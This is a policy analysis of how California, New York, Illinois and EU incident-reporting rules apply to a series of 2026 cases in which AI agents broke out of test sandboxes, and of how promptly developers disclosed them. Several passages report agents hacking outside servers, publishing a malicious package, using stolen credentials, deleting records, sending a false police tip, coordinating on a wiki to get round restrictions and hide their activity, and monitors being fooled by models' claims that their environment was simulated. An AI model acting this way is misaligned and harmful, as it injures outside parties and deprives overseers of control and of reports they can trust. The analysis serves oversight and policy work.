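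Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest part to establish. Arnold and Llerena consider a breach with limited financial harm and no injuries far less severe than one that kills 50 people or destroys $1bn of property. They also observe that most improvements in a model's abilities make its actions potentially more consequential, so greater potential consequences alone cannot establish increased catastrophic risk.

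On the other side, the models in the breach carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three things in the definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its first public notice, and later described it as a "warning shot" for the world. The law also doesn't specify a baseline for the increase in risk. The risk had risen considerably from what OpenAI believed at the beginning of July, but the actual danger from these models had not changed since then, because the breach only revealed it.

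So a developer could decide in good faith that the breach was not reportable, and would have good reasons to prefer that conclusion. The report must give "the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident". For this breach, OpenAI would have had to write that its own models had deceived it and had shown an increased risk of mass death or enormous damage. SB 53 exempts the report from public-records requests, but the state's Attorney General, who enforces the law, may pass it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law requires only that the sender first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, security and public safety.

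SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. Because the wording is so uncertain, a developer's denial that the risk had increased would often fall under that exemption.

SB 53's wording is therefore likely to cause the disputes that critics of reporting duties predict. But nobody would need to settle questions of deception or catastrophic risk to establish that OpenAI's agents had entered another company's servers without permission.

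Better evidence about models may not settle these questions either. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that there is no reliable way to minimise the problem. If they are right, a provision that depends on whether a model deceived someone will be hardest to apply to the models that are best at deceiving.

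### What California's officials decided

At a hearing of the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee on 10 August, Jonathan Snow said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Snow is a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, had reported in July that the law did not require OpenAI to disclose the breach.

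Snow spoke sixteen days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings, including those on doctored transcripts. The case for treating the breach as reportable became stronger after he spoke, but nobody appears to have published a full argument that OpenAI had to report it. Arnold and Llerena say only that the law arguably did not apply.

The reporting deadlines add to the problem, because a developer can say within three days that its agents entered someone else's servers but can hardly know by then whether they meant to deceive anyone. California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, a report would have been due on 4 August in California and on 23 July in the other two states. On 21 July OpenAI was still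 saying that its models had gone to Hugging Face for test solutions, an explanation that the outside investigators largely replaced five weeks later.

California could still investigate, and Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an inquiry into the breach. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that 15 Republican attorneys general from other states told OpenAI to keep its records. The attorneys general knew about the breach because Hugging Face and OpenAI had both disclosed it publicly. If Hugging Face had not noticed the breach and OpenAI had not disclosed it, California would have had no report to start from, and under its officials' interpretation OpenAI would not have broken any reporting rule.

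It is arguably a greater loss that the warnings before the attack were not reportable. Agents gained forbidden internet access on 26 May, and OpenAI says one of its teams noticed at around that time. If the access had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on about 10 June, a month before the attack. A 72-hour deadline counted from the 27 June alert would have fallen on 30 June. An official who received such a report might have asked why the tests were still running.

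A broader duty would not necessarily have produced those reports. The staff who dealt with the June alert did not think it serious enough to stop a test, so they might not have reported it to a government either. They would have needed a rule they could apply without understanding what the agents were doing.

SB 53 gives the state two other ways to learn about dangerous behaviour. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500m, must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Members of the public, who could include a hacked company, can also report incidents. The office must review developers' incident reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

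Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Because so few events qualify for reporting, a lack of reports could mean either that developers are complying or that they are ignoring the law.

### How three states came to share the definition

California's first attempt at an AI safety law, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Eight of the state's members of Congress objected that the dangers were hypothetical, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, who was running for Congress at the time, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach because the bill had several possible triggers.

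Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was narrowed in the Legislature. The San Francisco Public Press reports that lawmakers weakened a provision on reporting hacking incidents so that it applied only when physical harm occurred. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature lists other changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m and the removal of contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. The removal of contractors matters for sandbox failures because outside firms build some of the sandboxes. An employee of Irregular, which supplied the environment in Anthropic's case, might know about an open connection before anyone at Anthropic did.

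Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Chris Lehane of OpenAI argued for national rules instead of different rules in each state. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state law if they had made a safety agreement with a federal agency or signed the EU's code of practice. Collin McCune, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said the bill would put startups at a disadvantage.

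The Office of Senator Scott Wiener replied that the bill made the leading developers' existing voluntary commitments law, which would hold them all to the same rules. As for startups, several of SB 53's heavier obligations apply only to companies with more than $500m in revenue. The duty to report incidents applies to every frontier developer, but a company must train an extremely large model to count as one.

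New York's legislature passed a broader bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. According to the San Francisco Public Press, it required reports even of events that had only the potential for serious harm, and it set penalties of up to $30m for repeat offences. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected that its definition of a safety incident was extremely broad and unclear and that its 72-hour reporting deadline was very short. He expected developers to file many unnecessary reports, which would distract from the important ones.

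Alex Bores, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, replied that financial companies already have 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and that the bill required only a short initial report. He added that the bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100m on computing for their final training runs.

New York's final law keeps the 72-hour deadline but uses California's definition. Illinois adopted the same definition in SB 315. In his signing statement for SB 53, Newsom called the California law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The table compares the three laws with New York's earlier bill.

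| | California's SB 53 | New York's bill of 2025 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Actual harm, or deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | Potential for serious harm was enough | Essentially the same as California |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
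| What a report contains | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use | A short initial report | Little more than a date and a brief summary |
| In force | From 1 January 2026 | Replaced before it took effect | From the beginning of 2027 |

California's 24-hour reports go to whichever police or public safety agency is appropriate for the danger, so the Office of Emergency Services may not receive them.

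A narrow trigger is harder to justify when the required reports are short. If each report took months of investigation, a legislature might reasonably require one only for very serious events. Arnold and Llerena argue that laws requiring such short reports could cover many more events without adding much work. Whether Clark is right to worry about too many reports would then depend on how many near misses there are, which governments don't know.

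### Whether the definition is already out of date

California had no failures to base its definition of a critical safety incident on, so the definition differs from those that critics of reporting duties fear, which outlast the failures that prompted them. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the reporting thresholds when the Legislature passed SB 53.

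SB 53's drafters imagined something like the July breach. The law's opening findings mention AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, and it requires developers to explain how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. The Legislature knew about such events but chose to require reports of very few of them. The definition therefore excluded most sandbox failures from the day it took effect, rather than becoming outdated as the technology changed.

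The way the definition spread gives the critics better evidence. New York replaced a broader test with one that had never been applied to a real case. After the breach, California's officials found that the definition did not cover it. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still expected New York and Illinois to bring in essentially the same wording within weeks.

Because the three states share a definition, a developer needs only one legal analysis, which answers part of the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. But all three states will miss the same events, and researchers cannot compare a broad definition with a narrow one. They could still compare a 15-day deadline with a 72-hour one if any incidents meet the definition.

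Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The definition is part of the statute, however, so updating it requires another bill. According to the legislative analysis, California's Department of Technology may advise on redefining the law's scope, but it cannot make the change itself.

Legislators will also receive an annual report from the Office of Emergency Services on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first report. If the office treats other breakouts as it treated the Hugging Face breach, that report will leave out the events that would show legislators the definition is too narrow. They would have to learn of those events from journalists, victims and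 whatever developers choose to publish.

New York has set up an office, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the RAISE Act. Matias and Zhang still expect unreliable information, because there are no standards for reporting or analysing AI incidents and the Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict what officials can share from companies' assessments of their internal models, so the information may stay with the state that receives it. They give Illinois as their example.

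Five months is a short time for a legislature to act, and the states may still amend their laws in 2027. OpenAI, one of the companies that opposed SB 53, has asked for a stronger version. In a LinkedIn post on 21 August, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it said developers should have to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

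OpenAI's wording may fit the Hugging Face breach too closely. It would not clearly cover the Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, because that model did not need to defeat a security control or obtain anything confidential. A legislature that adopted the wording as its new test for reporting would be basing the law on the first famous case, which the critics warned against.

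## What developers disclosed without a duty in 2026, and when

OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face breach one day after linking it to its own agents. California officials say state law did not require the company to report anything. Critics of mandatory reporting think companies will often be this forthcoming when reporting is voluntary. The other failures of 2026 give that view mixed support. The organisation responsible sometimes published a detailed account within about a week, but at other times it said nothing until a newspaper asked or outsiders had found the evidence.

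### Accounts that nobody had demanded

Anthropic published its report on 30 July, six days after finding that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It described each attack, including behaviour that reflects badly on its models, although the two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing and it might have settled the matter with them privately. In one attack, Claude Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of code that programmers install. It needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. The model tried several ways of getting money to buy a number, failed, and eventually found a free email provider it could use. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real computers ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into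 that company's systems.

Anthropic also listed precautions that it and its contractor, Irregular, had missed, such as checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs while they ran. It promised to release the transcript of the PyPI attack and later did so.

California, New York and Illinois would have required none of these disclosures. The attacks injured nobody, so most parts of the states' shared definition of a critical safety incident don't apply. The provision on deceiving the developer also fits poorly, because Anthropic (2026) concluded in a longer September assessment that the models never tried to conceal evidence of their actions. Even for a reportable event, a developer could complete California's short report without admitting that better monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner.

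The September assessment also corrected the July report. Anthropic had first attributed the attacks mainly to a badly configured test, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that their environment was simulated. Its researchers then reran the PyPI transcript from particular points, changing the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real did little to change Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

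Anthropic now calls the behaviour misaligned. It thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

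In July, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials from a company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows. In September it added, among other things, that the model had deleted records.

Anthropic says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. After six days it could say whose systems its models had entered and roughly how, but it later said it had misjudged why they had done so. Other developers facing a legal deadline of 72 hours or 15 days could likewise report the basic facts more reliably than the reasons for a model's behaviour.

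The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 4 August, a week after its alarm went off. It gave the total number of runs, so readers can work out that agents misbehaved in about 8 per cent of them. California does not ask developers for the number of runs that went well, and without it an official cannot tell a rare failure from a common one. The state laws would not have applied to AISI anyway, because they bind developers, not those who test models for them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) identifies Mythos 5 as one of the models involved. Anthropic gave its own account of the episode at the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

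The state laws also don't cover Trajectory Labs or Epoch AI, whose website Trajectory's agents attacked in October. The two organisations published on the same day, so readers could compare the tester's account with the victim's. California's form for developers has no place for the victim's account, although a victim can send the state its own report.

Two of these three favourable examples come from evaluators. AISI is a public body with no product to sell, and Trajectory Labs' victim was ready to publish. Anthropic's July report is the best evidence that a developer will volunteer a failure that outsiders were unlikely to discover.

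One company's publication can also help others. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, OpenAI disclosed a test run with Irregular in which a fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real one. Irregular later said that its customers' disclosures all stemmed from the same problem in a single test scenario. It fixed the problem and notified those affected. Anthropic, however, says that each of the three incidents it reported in July involved a different scenario. When disclosure is voluntary, such a discrepancy can remain unexplained because no official can require the companies to resolve it.

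### Accounts that came late

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports that OpenAI's agents also made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, and appear to have coordinated with each other between May and June. They used the pages to exchange ways of completing tasks, getting round OpenAI's restrictions and hiding their activity. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups. One agent left the name of another page to try if its own disappeared, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*.

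The moderator had evidently noticed a problem, but the public did not learn of OpenAI's connection for more than two months. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the messages in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. About half the usernames appeared to refer to OpenAI. The researchers also noticed that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site after the activity, according to Antena 3's *Cum au evadat în roi agenții AI de la OpenAI*, which draws on a Reuters report.

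Reuters published the story on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" the next day. OpenAI officials had known for weeks, according to a later Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, also describes weeks of silence. Antena 3 reported that OpenAI's leaders learned of the incident only the week before. In all three accounts, OpenAI knew before the public did and kept quiet.

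Reuters reported that OpenAI held the information back while its executives dealt with the consequences of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said the German activity was unrelated to the breach and did not belong in its report on the breach. It also denies claims that its lawyers discouraged an investigation. If true, those claims would show that legal caution made a company less willing to look for failures, even though no law clearly required it to report them. They are weak evidence because OpenAI disputes them.

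In its 5 September statement, OpenAI said that its practices for disclosing misalignment needed to expand and that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment" arising in training, evaluation and deployment. The lack of a standard helps explain uncertainty about which odd behaviours deserve a public report, but a company does not need a standard to tell a website's owner that its agents have been writing on the site.

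OpenAI was late to disclose again in Australia, where one of its agents got into a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took a month to tell the government. It apologised for the delay and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, so at least part of that month was disclosure lag.

Google took longer, nearly two months, to disclose Gemini's attacks on three companies. If *The Wall Street Journal* had not asked about them, Google might have disclosed them later still, or never. This case and the German wiki are the clearest signs that companies do not reliably make early public disclosures when they are free to choose, even if they have plenty of staff to investigate and write reports.

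Anthropic's disclosures of 9 October, which are harder to classify, included a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions forbade steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached investigators.

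Anthropic also described a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form. In another test, after a university's analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run commands there. Anthropic considers all these events much less serious than the breaches it reported in July and September.

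Anthropic published voluntarily, but some of the most striking details came from others. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reports that the police disclosed the false tip in a press release that morning. Anthropic had told the police that it planned to publish, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), so the press release probably did not force it to do so. Anthropic did not name the outside organisations, saying that some had asked it not to. *The New York Times* reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted visa applications to the State Department, and a department spokesman then said there were 20. All of them were incomplete, so officials never processed them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

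Withholding names can be reasonable, particularly if publishing them would reveal a security weakness. But it also lets a developer describe a false visa application as an unintended form submission, which attracts less attention. An authority that receives the names in confidence could check whether the milder description is fair.

### How long people waited

The table separates the time each organisation took to discover an event from the time it then took to tell anyone. Dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year, and a dash marks an unclear date.

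| Event | When it happened | Discovery (detection lag) | Notice to those affected | Publication (time since discovery) | Who forced publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude breaches three organisations | From April | 24 July (about three months) | 27 July, to the two it could reach | 30 July (six days) | Nobody, though OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search |
| Claude breaches others in a fourth incident | January | August (about seven months) | By September | September (weeks) | Nobody |
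| Agents take 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests | 25 to 28 July | 28 July (three days at most) | — | 4 August (seven days) | Nobody |
| Trajectory Labs' agents attack Epoch AI's website | October | — | — | Autumn, on the same day as Epoch AI | Nobody, though each expected the other to publish |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | — | — | A month later | By November | — |
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki as a message board | May to June | By late August (about three months) | — | 5 September (one to several weeks) | Outside researchers and Reuters |
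| Gemini hacks three companies | — | — | — | After nearly two months | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September (72 days) | 7 October | 9 October (11 days) | Probably nobody, though the police also announced it that day |
| Claude submits 20 visa applications | August 2025 and May, by one account | Late September (up to 13 months) | 8 October | 9 October (about two weeks) | *The New York Times*, as to the agency's identity |

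Anthropic took far longer to discover the events in its cases than to disclose them. If a 72-hour rule had covered the false tip, the Philadelphia police would have heard about it by 1 October instead of on 7 October. California's 15-day limit would have expired on 13 October, and by then Anthropic had told the police and the public.

A deadline would have made more difference to OpenAI and Google. If the Australian government had been entitled to notice within 72 hours of discovery, it could have learned of the intrusion weeks earlier. The same rule would have let officials ask about the German wiki before Reuters published, if it covered that kind of event.

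The visa applications may have the longest detection lag in the table, but press reports give different dates for them. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official for 19 applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, which relies on other outlets, puts the one application in May and the 19 in August 2026. Anthropic took about 13 months to find most of the applications if PJ Media's dates are right, but found them within two months if HuffPost Greece's are. PJ Media's version has the better source, but Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the dates.

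In July, Anthropic began looking for failures in cybersecurity tests in which the model should have had no internet access. Its automated search of the transcripts missed a set in which the model had also had access. The company noticed this in August only because it was assembling files for an outside review by METR, which had not yet started. It found the January breach in that set.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet use, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer reading. This search found the four known breaches and no others as serious. The company next looked for milder cases, including in tests where it had allowed the model onto the internet, and found the police tip and the visa forms.

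More searching will not find everything, because developers use AI to read the transcripts and the AI can accept false claims in them. Anthropic tested a new monitor on its own incidents, and it missed the PyPI attack because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. METR had similar trouble with the Hugging Face transcripts. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI it used "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In Anthropic's tests, however, its newer live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

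### What followed for the companies

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, California's attorney general opened an inquiry, which led to a subpoena, and Senator Josh Hawley began his own inquiry in September. Critics of a reporting duty worry about this kind of scrutiny, and OpenAI faced it without such a duty. But Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew of its own involvement, and investigators might have reached OpenAI anyway. It is hard to say how much of the scrutiny came from the disclosure and how much from the breach.

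The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An FTC official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, which would mean the disclosure did not prompt it. The investigation covers the industry, including companies that have not published failures.

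Anthropic's October report drew criticism from the Philadelphia police and led the White House to demand that AI companies notify those affected by such incidents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* describes a filing for Anthropic's planned share sale, in which the company warns investors that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could lead to investigations, enforcement or visa action against its staff. The warning concerns its advocacy, not its incident reports, but a company that sees this risk in arguing for regulation may see a similar one in describing its own failures to regulators.

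The German wiki case is the best evidence that official and public reaction made a developer quieter. If Reuters is right, OpenAI delayed that disclosure partly because it was still dealing with the fallout from an earlier one. But Reuters refers to the fallout in general and does not single out the inquiries. OpenAI would also have been busy repairing its systems and answering customers.

Evaluators may also risk losing access to models if they publish what they find. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report from September that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI before its release. This was about a month after AISI had published its account of Mythos 5's behaviour. A developer that cut off a tester for publishing would give other testers a reason to stay silent. Only their timing links the two events, though, and Anthropic could have had many other reasons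 for withholding the model.

In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026). Anthropic's assessment that month was several times as long as its July report and much more critical of its models. It also promised a regular process for publishing what the company learns about model behaviour, with criteria for what it will report and when. Anthropic published its October report nine days after the FTC investigation became public, and included events that had done almost no harm.

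Anthropic also gave outside investigators better terms than OpenAI had. OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood Research to one week of events and a few days in its offices. Anthropic's agreement with METR lasts eight weeks, with an option to extend it, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. Criticism of OpenAI's restrictions may have influenced those terms, or the two companies may usually handle outside investigations differently.

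By September, silence had become riskier for developers because outsiders were searching for traces of misbehaving agents. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that the research lab Transluce found a failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI. OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. A developer that expects to be found out has good reason to publish first, whatever its view of regulators, so such disclosures don't show that inquiries encourage candour.

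No public evidence shows that the inquiries reduced later disclosure. The rise in reports does not show that they increased it, partly because Anthropic was searching thousands of times as many transcripts in September as in July and would have had more to report even if its willingness to disclose had not changed.

### Failures missing from the table

The table includes only events that somebody eventually disclosed, so it cannot show how often developers keep failures to themselves. It probably makes voluntary publication look better than it is.

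METR has seen some of what is missing. In May 2026 it published a report on the risks from agents that developers use internally, using non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had escaped from sandboxes, fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. Many of the incidents may have been minor, and not all were sandbox failures. But METR had counted them before Anthropic, AISI or OpenAI made any of the disclosures in the table. The four companies were evidently willing to tell a trusted outsider about failures in some detail before the July breach drew wide attention to the subject.

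A developer can also disclose only the problems it knows about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that filters against dangerous biological content had been off in its contractors' conversations with its models. This was not a sandbox failure, but Anthropic concluded from it that similar undiscovered problems were now more likely. It raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

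The lags in the table have the same bias. Suppose a developer has four failures and finds three of them after one, two and three months. The average detection lag is two months because the undetected fourth failure is not counted. If the developer then searches its old records and finds the fourth after a year, the average rises to four and a half months, so the more thorough search makes its record look worse. Something similar happened to Anthropic when it discovered the January breach and, if PJ Media's dates are right, the visa applications.

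For the same reason, the number of entries is a poor guide to which developer is least safe. Anthropic has four rows in the table and Google has one, but Anthropic has described a search of hundreds of millions of transcripts. A company with no entries may have excellent sandboxes or may never have checked them. After the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed that two in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. More have followed, but to compare developers fairly, they would need to run similar searches and publish how many transcripts they examined, including when they found nothing.

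## The European duty to report serious incidents

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the European Union, although California's officials concluded that it had no duty to report the breach to them. The EU's law appears to be the only binding one that has led a developer to notify a government of a sandbox failure.

Wei and Heim found that by July 2025 only the EU and China had adopted duties to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. The European duty took effect the following month, but the European Commission could not fine developers for ignoring it until 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI announced its part in the breach.

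### What a developer must report

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act imposes this duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reports go to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

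The Act does not specify how many days "undue delay" allows, but the Code of Practice does. The Code is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed all of it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Under the Code, the deadline for a first report depends on what the model's involvement led to.

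| Consequence | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company therefore has twice as long to report a death as a hacked server, perhaps because other potential victims of an attack need a quick warning. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The deadlines for the first report run from the company's discovery that its model was involved, so they limit how long it can wait to report an incident after that discovery, but not how long the discovery takes.

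The Code also requires much more detail than California's short form. The company has to give the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and its own response. It must eventually add an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed and any related pattern, such as earlier near misses. A complete report on the Hugging Face breach should therefore explain why the June and July warnings had so little effect. However, GovAI points out that the European rules do not require an independent investigation, so the AI Office would have to rely on OpenAI's account.

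According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure companies' lawyers, but it isn't a safe harbour, since the Commission can still investigate whatever the report describes.

### Whether the breach was a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the following:

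- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that companies have widely criticised it for this.

A narrow reading of the definition probably excludes the Hugging Face breach. The agents injured nobody, and a site for sharing AI models is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. Cleaning up dozens of compromised servers costs money, but the Act doesn't specify when harm to property becomes serious. The argument based on fundamental rights is slightly better, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and the theft of personal data might qualify. HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm, noted in July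 that Hugging Face was still assessing whether the breach had affected partners' or customers' data.

The Commission's non-binding guidelines take a wider view and count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. An attack on another company's servers easily qualifies. A developer could argue that neither guidelines nor a voluntary code can add to a list in the Act, but if it had signed the Code, it would then have to explain why it had promised to report such breaches within five days.

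Herbosch and his co-author, Hannes Bastians, conclude that the breach was reportable. One way to reach that conclusion is through a purposive reading, which interprets a law in light of its aims, as European courts often do. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks that include cyber offences and AI acting outside human control, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office could hardly check that a developer was addressing these risks if the developer could stay silent after its agents had spent days hacking another company.

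Even on a purposive reading, the definition requires a consequence, and an agent that escapes, looks around and leaves may cause none. In July, a court could at least have considered the victim and the stolen credentials. The next escape may be just as informative about a developer's controls without having any consequence that could meet the definition.

The definition of a serious incident fits Article 55 awkwardly, partly because it also serves Article 73, a separate duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure. The European Commission has drafted guidance on Article 73. The definition refers to the malfunction of an AI system, while Article 55 is about models, and it suits a product that fails in a customer's hands better than a model that misbehaves on its developer's own computers.

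The draft guidance also supports the critics' worry about early definitions. In January, *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objected that the guidance assumed a single system causing a single event. Its example was pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and pushed up prices without explicit coordination. Six months later, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined in one attack. The guidance does not apply to Article 55, but it shows how quickly drafters' assumptions can become outdated. California would need a new law to change its definition, but the Commission can rewrite its guidance without one.

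### Whether the Act covers a test at all

OpenAI had a stronger argument for not reporting the breach than the one based on the definition. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, of the think tank CEP, points out that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, while the reporting duty applies to providers of models already on it. He concludes that the breach probably falls outside the duty. This gap matters especially for sandbox failures because, he says, developers run the most demanding tests of a model's abilities before they release it.

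OpenAI had already released one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, argues that this model was a product available in Europe and that OpenAI therefore had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. But The Next Web notes that OpenAI called the other model, an unreleased research model, chiefly responsible for the hacking. If the duty depended on which model did more of the hacking, OpenAI would have had to work that out before it knew whether it had to report. It might never have found a clear answer, because hundreds of agents were sharing messages and exploits.

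The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and lawyers disagree about whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world test if the model escapes. MLex (2026) reports that the point is unclear and that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to update the Act. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, specialists generally think the Act does not apply to these incidents, but a Commission official told Euronews that it could apply if a model broke out of its test environment and the escape affected the EU market.

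The official's position makes sense as policy, because outsiders need protection from a developer's experiments whether or not the model is on sale. But it fits the text of the Act less well. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on its wards fits that definition, but OpenAI did not intend its models to test themselves on Hugging Face.

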